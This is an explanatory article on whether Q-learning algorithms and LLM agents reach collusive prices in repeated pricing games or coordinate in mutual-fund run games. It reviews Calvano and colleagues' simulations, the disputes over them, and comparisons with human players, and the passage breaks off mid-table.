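# Do Q-learning algorithms and large language models coordinate in pricing games and run games?

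## Strategic complementarities and the two kinds of agent

A game has strategic complementarities when each player's incentive to raise an action grows as the other players raise theirs. Price competition between similar products often has this structure, and so do bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technologies. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) works out what economic theory predicts for such games, whether players choose by reasoning or learn from experience.

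Software now makes some of these choices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. Economists and computer scientists have responded by putting software agents into simulated markets and funds. Many of their experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Newer ones use LLM agents, which are large language models that receive the game as text and reply with an action.

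### A pricing game and a run game

In one market that Bichler and colleagues simulate, two firms with no costs sell similar products. A firm that charges p while its rival charges q sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q units. If the rival charges 0.20, raising the price from 0.30 to 0.40 cuts the firm's profit from 0.099 to 0.096, because too many customers leave. If the rival charges 0.60, the same increase raises profit from 0.171 to 0.192. The firm's best price is 0.267 + q/3, so it rises by 0.10 whenever the rival's price rises by 0.30. Both firms are at their best price only when each charges 0.40. At this price, called the Nash price, each firm earns 0.144 and neither can gain by changing only its own price in a single round. A single owner of both firms would charge 0.80 and earn 0.192 per firm.

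For the run game, consider the mutual fund in Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem their share now or hold it. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1 the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W of the others redeem, an investor who stays receives

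(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ, the fundamental, is the underlying strength of the fund on a scale from 0 to 1. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else leaves and 1.125 if ten others do. At twenty it pays exactly 1, the same as redeeming, and if all 29 others leave it pays 0.79. Each departure makes the next one more attractive.

### One equilibrium or two

A coordinated outcome means something different in the pricing game than in the fund. The one-shot pricing game has a single equilibrium, at a price of 0.40. Two sellers who both charge 0.80 are not in equilibrium, because either could cut to 0.53 and earn 0.256 that round, leaving the rival with 0.064. A lasting supracompetitive price, meaning one above the Nash price, therefore needs an explanation.

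Repetition can supply one. Suppose the rival would respond to a cut by charging 0.40 in every later round. The cut then gains the seller 0.064 once and loses it 0.048 in each of those rounds, so it stops paying once the seller values next round's profit at more than about 57 per cent of this round's. Economists call it tacit collusion when the prospect of such punishment keeps prices up without any communication. The other usual explanation is a failure of learning, in which the seller has not found out that a cut would pay. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) stress the difference in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, since firms would soon drop an algorithm that grossly fails to optimise. They point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak that fear of punishment cannot explain, because algorithms with no memory and no regard for the future held back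 output even more than far-sighted ones with memory.

Papers differ in what they call "algorithmic collusion". Fish and colleagues and Bichler and colleagues both apply the term to high prices, whatever produces them. High prices can also arise without punishment or failed learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) analyse a seller who commits to a no-regret algorithm, one that in the long run does at least as well on average as the best fixed price in hindsight. If a second seller then even roughly optimises against it, prices end up close to the monopoly level, although neither seller's algorithm encodes a threat and both pursue their own revenue. A high price alone is therefore poor evidence of what caused it.

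The fund needs no such explanations. At θ = 0.6, "everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are both equilibria of the game played once, with no memory and no threats. What theory leaves open is which of them the investors select. (The choice disappears at the extremes. At θ = 0.4 staying pays at most 0.80, so everyone should leave; at θ = 0.9 it pays 1.18 even if all the others go.)

Game theorists usually discuss this selection problem through the stag hunt. Two hunters choose separately. A stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. One hunter's payoffs might be:

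| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it gives every player the most. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant because, against an opponent equally likely to do either, hunting hare yields 3 and hunting stag yields only 2 on average. A hunter should hunt stag only if the chance that the other does so exceeds three quarters. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, that threshold would fall to one quarter, and the stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the two concepts, proposed in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and adopted risk dominance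 as the criterion.

Redeeming from the fund corresponds to hunting hare in the stag hunt. It pays a sure 1, while holding pays 1.20 if everybody holds. Risk dominance in this form applies only to games with two players and two actions. For thirty investors, the closest equivalent comes from global-game theory, where each investor sees the fundamental with a small private error and only one equilibrium may remain.

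### What adaptive players should reach

Milgrom and Roberts study supermodular games, which formalize strategic complementarity. In these games, players can rank their actions from low to high, and a player's gain from moving up never shrinks when others move up. Milgrom and Roberts prove that such a game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium and that adaptive players eventually stay between the two.

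The pricing example shows why. Prices run from 0 to 1. The best reply to a rival who charges 0 is 0.267, and the best reply rises with the rival's price, so no price under 0.267 is worth charging. Once neither seller goes below 0.267, no price under 0.356 is worth charging either, and repeating the step raises the floor to 0.385 and then 0.395. The ceiling falls in the same way, from 1 to 0.60, then 0.467, 0.422 and 0.407. The floor and ceiling converge to 0.40. For reinforcement learning, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends one run of best replies from the lowest actions and one from the highest, because together they bracket every equilibrium of the game.

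So if there is only one equilibrium, adaptive players should reach it from any starting point. Milgrom and Roberts show that price competition has a single equilibrium with linear demand, and also with logit demand, which Calvano and colleagues later used in their two-firm market. The theorem doesn't rule out any outcome for the fund at θ = 0.6, because the lowest equilibrium is that nobody redeems and the highest is that everybody does. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that this can happen.

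Play is "adaptive" if, after some date, each player chooses only actions that are justifiable given how the others have played recently. An action is unjustifiable only if some alternative would have done better against everything in the range of the rivals' recent play. This condition is mild enough that players meet it whether they reply to last round's prices, reply to the average of all past rounds, or update beliefs by Bayes' rule.

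Players who experiment violate the adaptive-learning condition in the rounds when they experiment. Milgrom and Roberts set those rounds aside and show that the bounds hold for the rest. They extend this result to players who know nothing about their rivals and simply try actions and keep whichever does best on average. But the extension assumes that players never stop experimenting altogether, and many pricing algorithms do stop, or nearly stop. Tacit collusion also violates the condition. Against a rival who has charged 0.80 for a long time, the only justifiable price is 0.53, so a seller who stays at 0.80 for fear of a price war is not adaptive, and the theorem does not rule out this behaviour.

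Bichler and colleagues point out that the classic adaptive rules also require a player to see what rivals do, whereas an online seller may see only its own profit. They partly address this by proving that "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely pick an action once its average payoff has fallen clearly behind another's, end up at or very near the Nash price in symmetric markets with standard demand models. Simulations of 250,000 rounds with other common methods mostly gave the same result. The exception was UCB, a method that favours actions it has tried less often, and it priced high only against a copy of itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly reports that independent Q-learners settle near the Nash action in a small price-setting game and a small quantity-setting game.

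Not knowing the market therefore does not by itself move prices away from the baseline. Whether prices depart from it depends on the learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes the high prices in other simulations either to algorithms that learn tit-for-tat or to statistical mistakes.

### How a Q-learner plays

A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each state it can be in and a column for each action. For Calvano and colleagues the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices that makes 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 entries. Each entry, written Q(s, a), estimates the total value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each round the algorithm revises only the entry it has just used:

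new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × best Q in the next state].

Here π is the profit just earned. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the new experience relative to the old estimate. The discount factor δ is the weight on future profits. When δ is 0, only the current round's profit counts.

Go back to the two sellers, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that both charged 0.80 last round. One of them now tries 0.55 while the other stays put, and earns 0.256. Its table had valued this move at 1.80. The next state is "I charged 0.55, the rival 0.80", and the best entry in that row is 1.60, because price cuts have tended to bring on low prices. The revised entry is

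0.9 × 1.80 + 0.1 × (0.256 + 0.9 × 1.60) = 1.79.

The estimate fell because the next state had a low value, even though the seller earned 0.256, well above the 0.192 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. A Q-learner can come to avoid price cuts through many small revisions like this one, without anyone having programmed it to.

To fill in the table, the algorithm has to try actions that look inferior. The usual rule, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. In most experiments ε shrinks over time. Anand and colleagues multiply it by 0.99999 each round, so the algorithm chooses at random about 37 per cent of the time around round 100,000 and under 1 per cent of the time by round 500,000.

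Q-learning finds the best policy for a single decision-maker in a stable environment, given enough exploration and suitable learning rates. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) restates the conditions. The guarantee doesn't hold in a game because the rival is learning too, so the value of an action keeps changing while the algorithm estimates it. Calvano and colleagues therefore have to check after running the algorithms whether their sellers have settled on a strategy and whether either could do better with a different one.

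Not every Q-learner looks ahead. The investors of Anand and colleagues follow a shorter rule:

new Q(θ, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(θ, a) + α × π.

The investor's rule has no discount factor, and the state is the strength of the fund, not what others did before. Each entry is an average of past payoffs, weighted towards recent ones. With α = 0.1, slightly more than half of the weight falls on the last seven times the investor took that action in that state. If the seller above used this rule and had an old estimate of 0.200 for the price cut, the estimate would rise to 0.206. It would never include the retaliation in the next round.

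Punishment can deter a learner only if the learner remembers the last round and gives weight to future payoffs. Calvano and colleagues removed the memory in one test and most of the weight on the future in another, and prices were close to the Nash level in both. So when averaging learners sustain high prices, something other than punishment must be keeping prices up. But in a run game, averaging learners can settle on either equilibrium, since neither depends on punishment.

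### How a language model plays

An LLM agent has no table and, in these experiments, no training phase. Its underlying model stays fixed throughout, and it learns during the game only through text.

In the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues, each seller is a language model that receives a new prompt every period. The prompt begins with a plain-language instruction to maximise the user's profit in the long run. It then gives the seller's cost per unit, a line meant to discourage prices above a certain ceiling, and a table of up to 100 past periods with every firm's price and the seller's own sales and profit. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the prompt also includes the "plans and insights" the model wrote in the previous period. The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. A run lasts 300 periods. The sellers cannot exchange messages, and the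 prompt includes neither the demand formula nor the fact that the competitor is a computer.

Anand and colleagues give the LLM a much simpler task. They call the model separately for each investor, with no history or notes. Each prompt contains the payoff formula, the number of investors and the value of θ, and the model must answer with one word, "redeem" or "stay". The Q-learning investors in the same study are not given the formula and instead learn from their payoffs over 500,000 rounds.

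An agent in that position can only reason about the others. The bounds of Milgrom and Roberts still apply, because they cover every rationalizable choice, meaning one that a player can defend with consistent beliefs about what everyone else will do and why. At θ = 0.6 the bounds exclude neither staying nor redeeming. An investor who expects fewer than twenty others to redeem should stay, one who expects more than twenty should redeem, and the prompt gives no reason to expect either. Copies of one model with identical prompts could still answer differently, because the replies of language models vary from call to call. Anand and colleagues set the model's randomness to its minimum and repeat the exercise three times to limit this variation.

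### Measuring how high prices are

Markets differ in their units, so researchers rescale their results. The profit index is

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

which is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the joint-monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues call it the profit gain and write it Δ. The price index puts prices in place of profits. In the example market, with Nash and monopoly prices of 0.40 and 0.80, the two can diverge considerably:

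| Prices of the two sellers | Average profit | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.192 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.189 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.160 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so moderate prices yield a high profit index. Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while profit falls, and some of the language-model sellers in Fish and colleagues' study do price above that level. When one seller cuts its price from 0.80 to 0.53 and the other keeps its price unchanged, the profit index falls by twice as much as the price index.

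Small positive values of the profit index also need careful interpretation, because algorithms choose from a grid of prices that may not contain the exact Nash price. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers charging the nearest available price above the Nash price would have an index of about 0.12 without any collusion.

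## Q-learning sellers in a two-firm market

Much of the work on pricing algorithms since 2020 builds on or disputes a simulation by Calvano and colleagues. In it, two competing Q-learning sellers learned to charge well above the Nash price and to retaliate when one of them cut its price. Researchers have since disagreed about whether retaliation is what keeps such prices high, and whether firms would run algorithms like these for long enough, and closely enough in step, to get the same result.

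### The market and the sellers

Each firm makes its product at a cost of 1 per unit. Buyers choose one of the two products or buy nothing. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose firm 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1].

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. μ, which equals 0.25 here, measures how different the two products are. When μ is lower, more buyers switch over a small price difference. Economists call this formula logit demand and use it widely in empirical work.

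With these numbers the Nash price is about 1.47. Each firm then serves 47 per cent of buyers and earns 0.223 a round. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93, sell each product to 36 per cent of buyers and earn 0.337 a round on each. The sellers pick from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so neighbouring prices are about 0.04 apart.

Both sellers have a one-round memory. The discount factor is 0.95, well above the minimum of roughly 0.40 needed for the threat of a permanent price war to sustain the monopoly price in this market. Each entry in a seller's Q-table starts at the long-run profit that the entry's price would earn against a rival that chooses prices at random.

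Both sellers begin by choosing at random. The probability of exploring in round t is e^(−βt), and in the main experiment β is 0.000004, so a seller picks at random 67 per cent of the time at round 100,000, 14 per cent at round 500,000 and 2 per cent at round one million. Each of the 3,375 entries gets about 20 random visits on average. The learning rate is 0.15, so after 20 updates the starting value hardly matters.

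A run ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed, in any of the 225 states, for 100,000 rounds in a row. Calvano and colleagues did 1,000 runs with these settings. They also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, to check that their results did not depend on the particular values they chose. Nearly all runs met the stopping condition.

### Prices after training

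The average profit index in the main experiment was 0.85. Across the 10,000 combinations, the index ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90. Prices were almost always above the Nash level and rarely as high as the monopoly level. When the two sellers settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78, at which each earns 0.322.

Calvano and colleagues then checked whether the sellers were making a mistake. They held one seller's final strategy fixed, computed the best reply to it, and compared that with what the other seller did. In about half of the runs, both sellers were playing a best reply along the path that play followed, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the remaining runs the sellers came close, and over all runs the average loss from not playing the best reply was 0.2 per cent. Profits were no lower in the equilibrium runs than in the rest. The sellers did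 less well in situations that normal play never reaches, and very rarely had a strategy that was optimal in all of them. This is unsurprising, because the algorithms learn about such situations only by chance.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested how a seller reacts when its rival cuts its price. They took pairs of sellers that had finished learning and forced one seller in each pair to cut its price for a single round. After that round, both sellers followed their learned strategies.

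Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and the experimenters force one to cut its price to 1.58, which is close to the most profitable reply to 1.78. By the demand formula, the cutter earns 0.353 in that round, 0.031 more than before. In the next round, the other seller lowers its price by 13 per cent on average, to about 1.54, and the cutter, free to choose again, charges about 1.55. At these prices the cutter earns about 0.25, or 0.07 less than before the cut, so one round of retaliation costs it more than twice what it gained. Prices usually take a few more rounds to climb back, and in most cases the episode ends after five to seven rounds.

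Across all runs, such cuts lost money more than 95 per cent of the time. For pairs that started at 1.78, the cutter's discounted profits fell by 3 to 4 per cent.

Two details suggest that the sellers' response to a forced price cut is more than a drift back to the resting point. First, even when the cut is tiny, from 1.78 to 1.74, the other seller drops to about 1.54 and the cutter follows, so prices move much further from the resting point before they return. Second, the cutter stays low in the round after its cut, when it has only seen its rival charge 1.78. It has no reason to do this unless its Q-table already reflects the coming price war.

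The sellers never learned the textbook punishment, in which one price cut triggers permanently low prices. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because while both sellers still try random prices, one of them would soon trigger the punishment by accident. In 92 per cent of runs, the sellers returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible starting points.

Epivent and Lambin noticed that these sellers also respond with low prices when a rival *raises* its price, even though firms have no need to deter price increases. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that the collusion is still genuine, because textbook punishments also respond to any departure from the collusive price, including an increase. They conceded that it is puzzling for a trial-and-error learner to learn to behave this way.

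### Patience, more firms and messier markets

Less patient sellers charge less, as expected if fear of retaliation keeps prices up. The profit index falls smoothly as the discount factor falls, and at a discount factor of 0.35 it is 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. Contrary to theory, the index then rises slightly again as the discount factor approaches zero. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of the learning rule, because a lower discount factor gives more weight to the latest experience and so makes the estimates noisier.

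Other changes to the market lowered the index without bringing it near zero:

| Change to the two-firm market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| 100 available prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One firm's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| A firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Early laboratory experiments with human sellers had found tacit collusion often with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four, so an index of 0.56 for four algorithms was high by comparison. Part of the decline in the index as firms are added may reflect poorer learning rather than weaker incentives. A third firm increases the number of entries in each table from 3,375 to about 50,000, and a fourth increases it to over 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. With more exploration,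 three firms reached an index of about 0.75.

The figures in the table depend on the set-up. In a draft from early 2019, with different demand parameters and learning settings, Calvano and colleagues reported an index of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.70 for two, three and four firms. Random entry and exit did little to disrupt collusion in that draft, with an index of 0.76 or 0.86 depending on how long the newcomer stayed. In the published version, the same kind of change disrupted collusion the most. Fewer than one run in ten ended in equilibrium, and price cuts often paid. The finding that two patient sellers reach high prices is much more robust than any claim about how collusion holds up in a changing market.

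### High prices without retaliation

The first criticism is that Q-learners can reach high prices by error, which can look like cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explained how this happens between sellers that have no memory and so cannot retaliate. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has one action that is better whatever the other does, but both do better if neither takes it than if both do.

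Suppose two sellers each choose between a high and a low price. Each earns 3 if both choose high and 1 if both choose low. If they differ, the low-priced seller earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each seller keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each price and updates only the estimate for the price it just charged, giving the newest payoff a weight of 0.1. Both start with estimates of 3.00 for high and 2.90 for low. In round 1, seller A randomly tries the low price.

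| Round | A's price and profit | B's price and profit | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, 4 | high, 0 | 3.00, 3.01 | 2.70, 2.90 |
| 2 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 3.00, 2.81 | 2.70, 2.71 |
| 3 | high, 0 | low, 4 | 2.70, 2.81 | 2.70, 2.84 |
| 4 | low, 1 | low, 1 | 2.70, 2.63 | 2.70, 2.66 |
| 5 | high, 3 | high, 3 | 2.73, 2.63 | 2.73, 2.66 |

By round 5 both sellers are back at the high price, though neither planned this or punished the other. Once both charge the low price, their estimates for it fall quickly because they keep updating them. Their estimates for the high price barely change because neither seller is using it, so they still reflect the time when both prices were high. In effect, each seller compares what the high price earns when both charge it with what the low price earns when both charge it, and the high price looks better. Eventually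 another random trial restarts the cycle.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The sellers explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each seller's payoff depends on both prices. Coupling occurs only if a seller learns much more slowly about the price it is neglecting than about the price it is using. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms which update every action's estimate at the same speed avoid this coupling and learn not to play dominated actions, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the rival does.

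In the example, the low price earns exactly 1 more than the high price, whichever price the rival charges. Suppose seller A also updated its estimate for the price it did not charge, using the profit that price would have earned. The low price's estimate minus the high price's would then rise from −0.10 to 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 after a single round. It would keep rising towards 1, so seller A would never return to the high price.

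Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had reached a similar conclusion in simulations that first appeared in 2021. Their sellers offered identical products, so the cheaper one took the whole market. Sellers that updated only the price they had charged settled on prices well above cost, even when they had no memory or no concern for future profits. Sellers that updated all prices at once, using what each would have earned, were much less likely to settle on such high prices. This suggests that the design of the update rule produced the high prices, rather than a strategy of reward and punishment.

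### How much exploration is enough

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, answered that the difference came from how the algorithms explored. The sellers in Asker and colleagues' study started with estimates far above anything they could earn. They always charged the price with the highest estimate, never a random one, and switched to another price as actual earnings brought each estimate down. This makes a seller try every price early on, but it may never return to a price that it happened to try at a bad moment.

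In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues tested both methods in the market with identical products, where the unit cost is 1 and buyers pay up to 2. Sellers without memory that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never more than one step higher. Sellers that relied on high starting estimates ended far above cost. They then gave both kinds of seller a one-round memory. With a discount factor near zero, only the random explorers priced competitively. With a high discount factor, the random explorers earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits and retaliated against the forced price cut.

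This is good evidence against the idea that all high prices among Q-learners are errors. With the same method of exploration, prices rose only when the sellers both had a memory and valued future profits, as the punishment account predicts. In the note, Calvano and colleagues also concede that high prices sometimes result from failed learning. They point out that a seller can update all prices at once only if someone gives it knowledge of demand. They add that in Asker and colleagues' experiments, such sellers still learned to collude where punishment was possible.

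*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that outcomes that look collusive can come from too little exploration instead of clever strategy. The original study by Calvano and colleagues gives this some support. When exploration faded fastest, random trials reached each entry in the Q-table only about four times. Equilibrium play was then uncommon, yet the profit index stayed around 0.70 or higher, so a high index in those settings is weak evidence of collusion. But if errors were behind the high profits, one would expect the index to fall as exploration grew, and it did not. The index tended to be highest where sellers explored a lot and learned slowly, and harsher retaliation went with higher profits across all settings (a correlation of 0.76).

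### Training time and unfamiliar rivals

Critics have a stronger case about training time, which increases with exploration. At mid-range settings, sellers took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Profits begin to rise well before then, but only modestly at first.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion* (2026), which first circulated in 2022, object that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on time scales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, everything after round 100 carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight in a seller's objective, and in the first 100 rounds these sellers choose almost entirely at random. A firm with that objective would not wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for later profits. A discount factor much closer to 1 would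 suit rapid price changes better, but it does not easily solve the problem, because Q-learning works poorly there and the profit index starts to fall.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that firms would presumably train their algorithms in simulations before using them, so the slow phase would use only computing time. They also pointed to faster methods, and their 2023 note cites work by Frick in which algorithms of another type learned to collude much sooner.

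A firm that trains its algorithm in advance, however, cannot train it against the rival it will actually meet. To test how much this matters, Calvano and colleagues split up pairs of trained sellers and matched each seller with one it had not trained against. The sellers no longer explored, but they kept updating their tables. The profit index immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Each seller had learned to cooperate at particular prices and to react to particular moves, so it responded to the new rival's prices as if cooperation had broken down.

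The new pairs did recover, settling in less than a tenth of the original training time at an index somewhat below the old one. Switching exploration back on closed the remaining gap. Training in advance therefore gives an algorithm a head start, but it still has to learn to collude with each new rival. This matters to a firm because the relearning has to happen in the real market, with real losses, and at five minutes a round, a tenth of 850,000 rounds takes most of a year.

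### Several price patterns behind one average

High prices took several forms in the original study. Both sellers kept to the same constant price in only 28 per cent of runs. In another 37 per cent each seller's price was constant but the two differed, in 24 per cent the sellers alternated between two sets of prices, and in 12 per cent they went through longer cycles. The longer cycles brought somewhat lower profits and almost never formed an equilibrium.

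*Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (Siegieda, 2026) examines this variety directly, in a different market used earlier by Klein in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021). Two sellers with no costs offer identical products and take turns changing their prices. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and if their prices are equal, they split it. The sellers choose from seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. Each seller earns 0.125 a round when both charge the monopoly price of one half, and about 0.061 in the game's most competitive equilibrium.

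Siegieda ran the market 1,000 times for each of three combinations of memory and clustered the runs by their final prices. In the standard case, each seller remembers only the rival's last price. In another case, one seller remembers nothing, and in the third, one seller remembers two past prices.

| Final pattern (share of runs) | Both remember one price | One remembers nothing | One remembers two prices |
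|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/6 | none | 74% | none |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42% | 16% | 41% |
| Both charge 1/2 (monopoly) | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Price cycles | 30% | none | 5% |

The average profit in the standard case was 0.109, about what two sellers would earn by holding prices a little below the monopoly level, but only a quarter of the runs reached the monopoly price and nearly a third never settled on a price. In the runs that never settled, the sellers undercut each other step by step until one sharply raised its price, well before prices fell to the competitive level. Such a market would look competitive to a customer or regulator because prices are cut often, but each firm earned 0.094 on average. Klein had found that these cycles become more common as the number of available prices grows, so they may be more common in a market with a realistic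 number of prices than in this one.

Siegieda concludes that differences in memory stabilise collusion. The table supports this when one seller has a longer memory, since monopoly pricing doubles and cycles nearly vanish. It does not support it when one seller has no memory. Siegieda ranks prices in that case above those in the standard case, where both sellers remember one price, but the shares in the table imply an average price of about 0.23, against 0.42 in the standard case. Three quarters of the runs without memory ended at one sixth, a single step above cost, where a seller could undercut only by charging nothing. Calvano and colleagues treat this outcome as the competitive one when prices come in steps, so most of these runs settled on competition rather than collusion.

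The other quarter of those runs is harder to explain as collusion in the strict sense. A seller with no memory has one preferred price and cannot respond strategically to a price cut. It can only learn, slowly, that its own price is no longer profitable. If it charges one half, its rival could move to one third and earn 0.222 a round instead of 0.125 for as long as that learning takes. High prices that persist despite this opportunity look more like the errors that Banchio and Mantegazza describe than the price wars of the original study, though average profits would not distinguish the two.

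### The dispute in 2026

Few participants now argue that high prices alone prove collusion, and the 2023 exchange left little doubt that some Q-learners learn to punish. Theory has moved in the same direction. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, present what they believe is the first proof that several Q-learners converge in a repeated game. *Reinforcement learning and collusion*, a working paper from the University of Waterloo, gives conditions under which learning can settle on a collusive equilibrium and never settles on the Nash equilibrium. Both results concern where learning ends up, so they do not answer the objection that it takes too long.

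Den Boer and colleagues think competing firms would not reach collusive prices without an agreement. In the standard experiments, both firms commit to the same algorithm and start it at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices. They stick with it even though, according to den Boer and colleagues, the first alternative pricing rule one tries does better against it. Den Boer and colleagues argue that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement, which competition law already covers. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, also treat the choice of settings as a game between the designers. They argue that matching the settings closely enough for collusion typically requires some explicit collusion among the designers.

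The need for identical settings may be somewhat overstated. In their 2019 draft, Calvano and colleagues gave the two sellers different learning rates, one half or double the other, and the profit index stayed between 0.75 and 0.80. Different exploration speeds made even less difference. When a third, untrained seller joined two that had finished learning, the index reached 0.74, the same as when all three learned together. But every seller in these tests was a Q-learner with the same list of prices, and Calvano and colleagues described competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open problem. The claim that a firm would do better by switching to another rule is therefore more damaging, because if it is true, each firm has a reason to switch before any collusion forms.

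The two camps still draw different lessons for competition policy. Calvano and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their results should probably "ring an alarm bell", and proposed that authorities subpoena suspect algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet for authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or program them to collude.

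## People and Q-learners in the same games

Calvano and colleagues compared their sellers with the one-shot equilibrium. A competition authority would also want to know whether algorithms charge more than the people they replace. The early simulations gave only indirect evidence on this, because laboratory experiments with people had used different games. Later experiments have people and Q-learners play the same games. Q-learners collude more than people in some of these games and less in others, and a market that mixes the two can have lower prices than a market with only one kind of seller.

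### Why the game has to be the same

Small changes to a game alter how much people cooperate. Sellers in laboratory experiments tend to collude more when they set prices than when they set quantities. Prices are usually strategic complements, while quantities are usually strategic substitutes, meaning that a player's incentive to raise an action falls as others raise theirs. In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) tested whether this difference matters by itself. They avoided the words "price" and "quantity" and designed pairs of games with the same equilibrium, the same joint optimum, the same payoffs at both and the same payoff from the best defection. The games differed only in whether a player's best reply rose or fell as others raised their actions.

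In two of these games, players choose a number from 0 to 28. The Nash choice is 14, and joint payoffs are highest when both choose about 25.5. If one player goes from 14 up to 25.5, the other's best reply rises to 17.4 with complements but falls to 10.6 with substitutes. Potters and Suetens found significantly more cooperation with complements. Some pairs settled on full cooperation sooner, but most of the difference came from pairs that never fully cooperated, where best replies should matter most.

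Those games lasted a fixed number of rounds. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021) studied infinitely repeated games in *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* and found that first-round choices were more cooperative with substitutes than with complements. They attribute this to cooperation being less risky with substitutes. The difference disappeared in later rounds, when players with complements were more willing to follow a partner's cooperative move.

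### Two firms and three

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used a market simple enough for both people and Q-learners. Sixty computerised buyers each want one unit and pay at most 4. Firms have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The cheapest firm serves everyone, and firms that tie for cheapest share the buyers. The best reply to a rival's price of 4 is 3, and the best reply to 3 is 2, so these prices too are strategic complements. The monopoly price is 4. Werner uses 1 as the Nash price, since it is an equilibrium with either two or three firms. (So is 0, and with two firms so is 2.)

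The study had 313 participants. Those who set prices played three repeated games, with new rivals each time, and each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round. The Q-learners used the equivalent discount factor of 0.95 and based their prices on the previous round's prices. They trained only against each other. Werner tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, simulated 1,000 markets for each, and scored the resulting strategies by how much they earned and how often they were a best reply. The main comparison with people uses the settings that produced the top-scoring strategy.

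After training, two Q-learners charged 3.97 on average and three charged 2.26. People's average prices rose from game to game:

| Sellers | First game | Second game | Third game |
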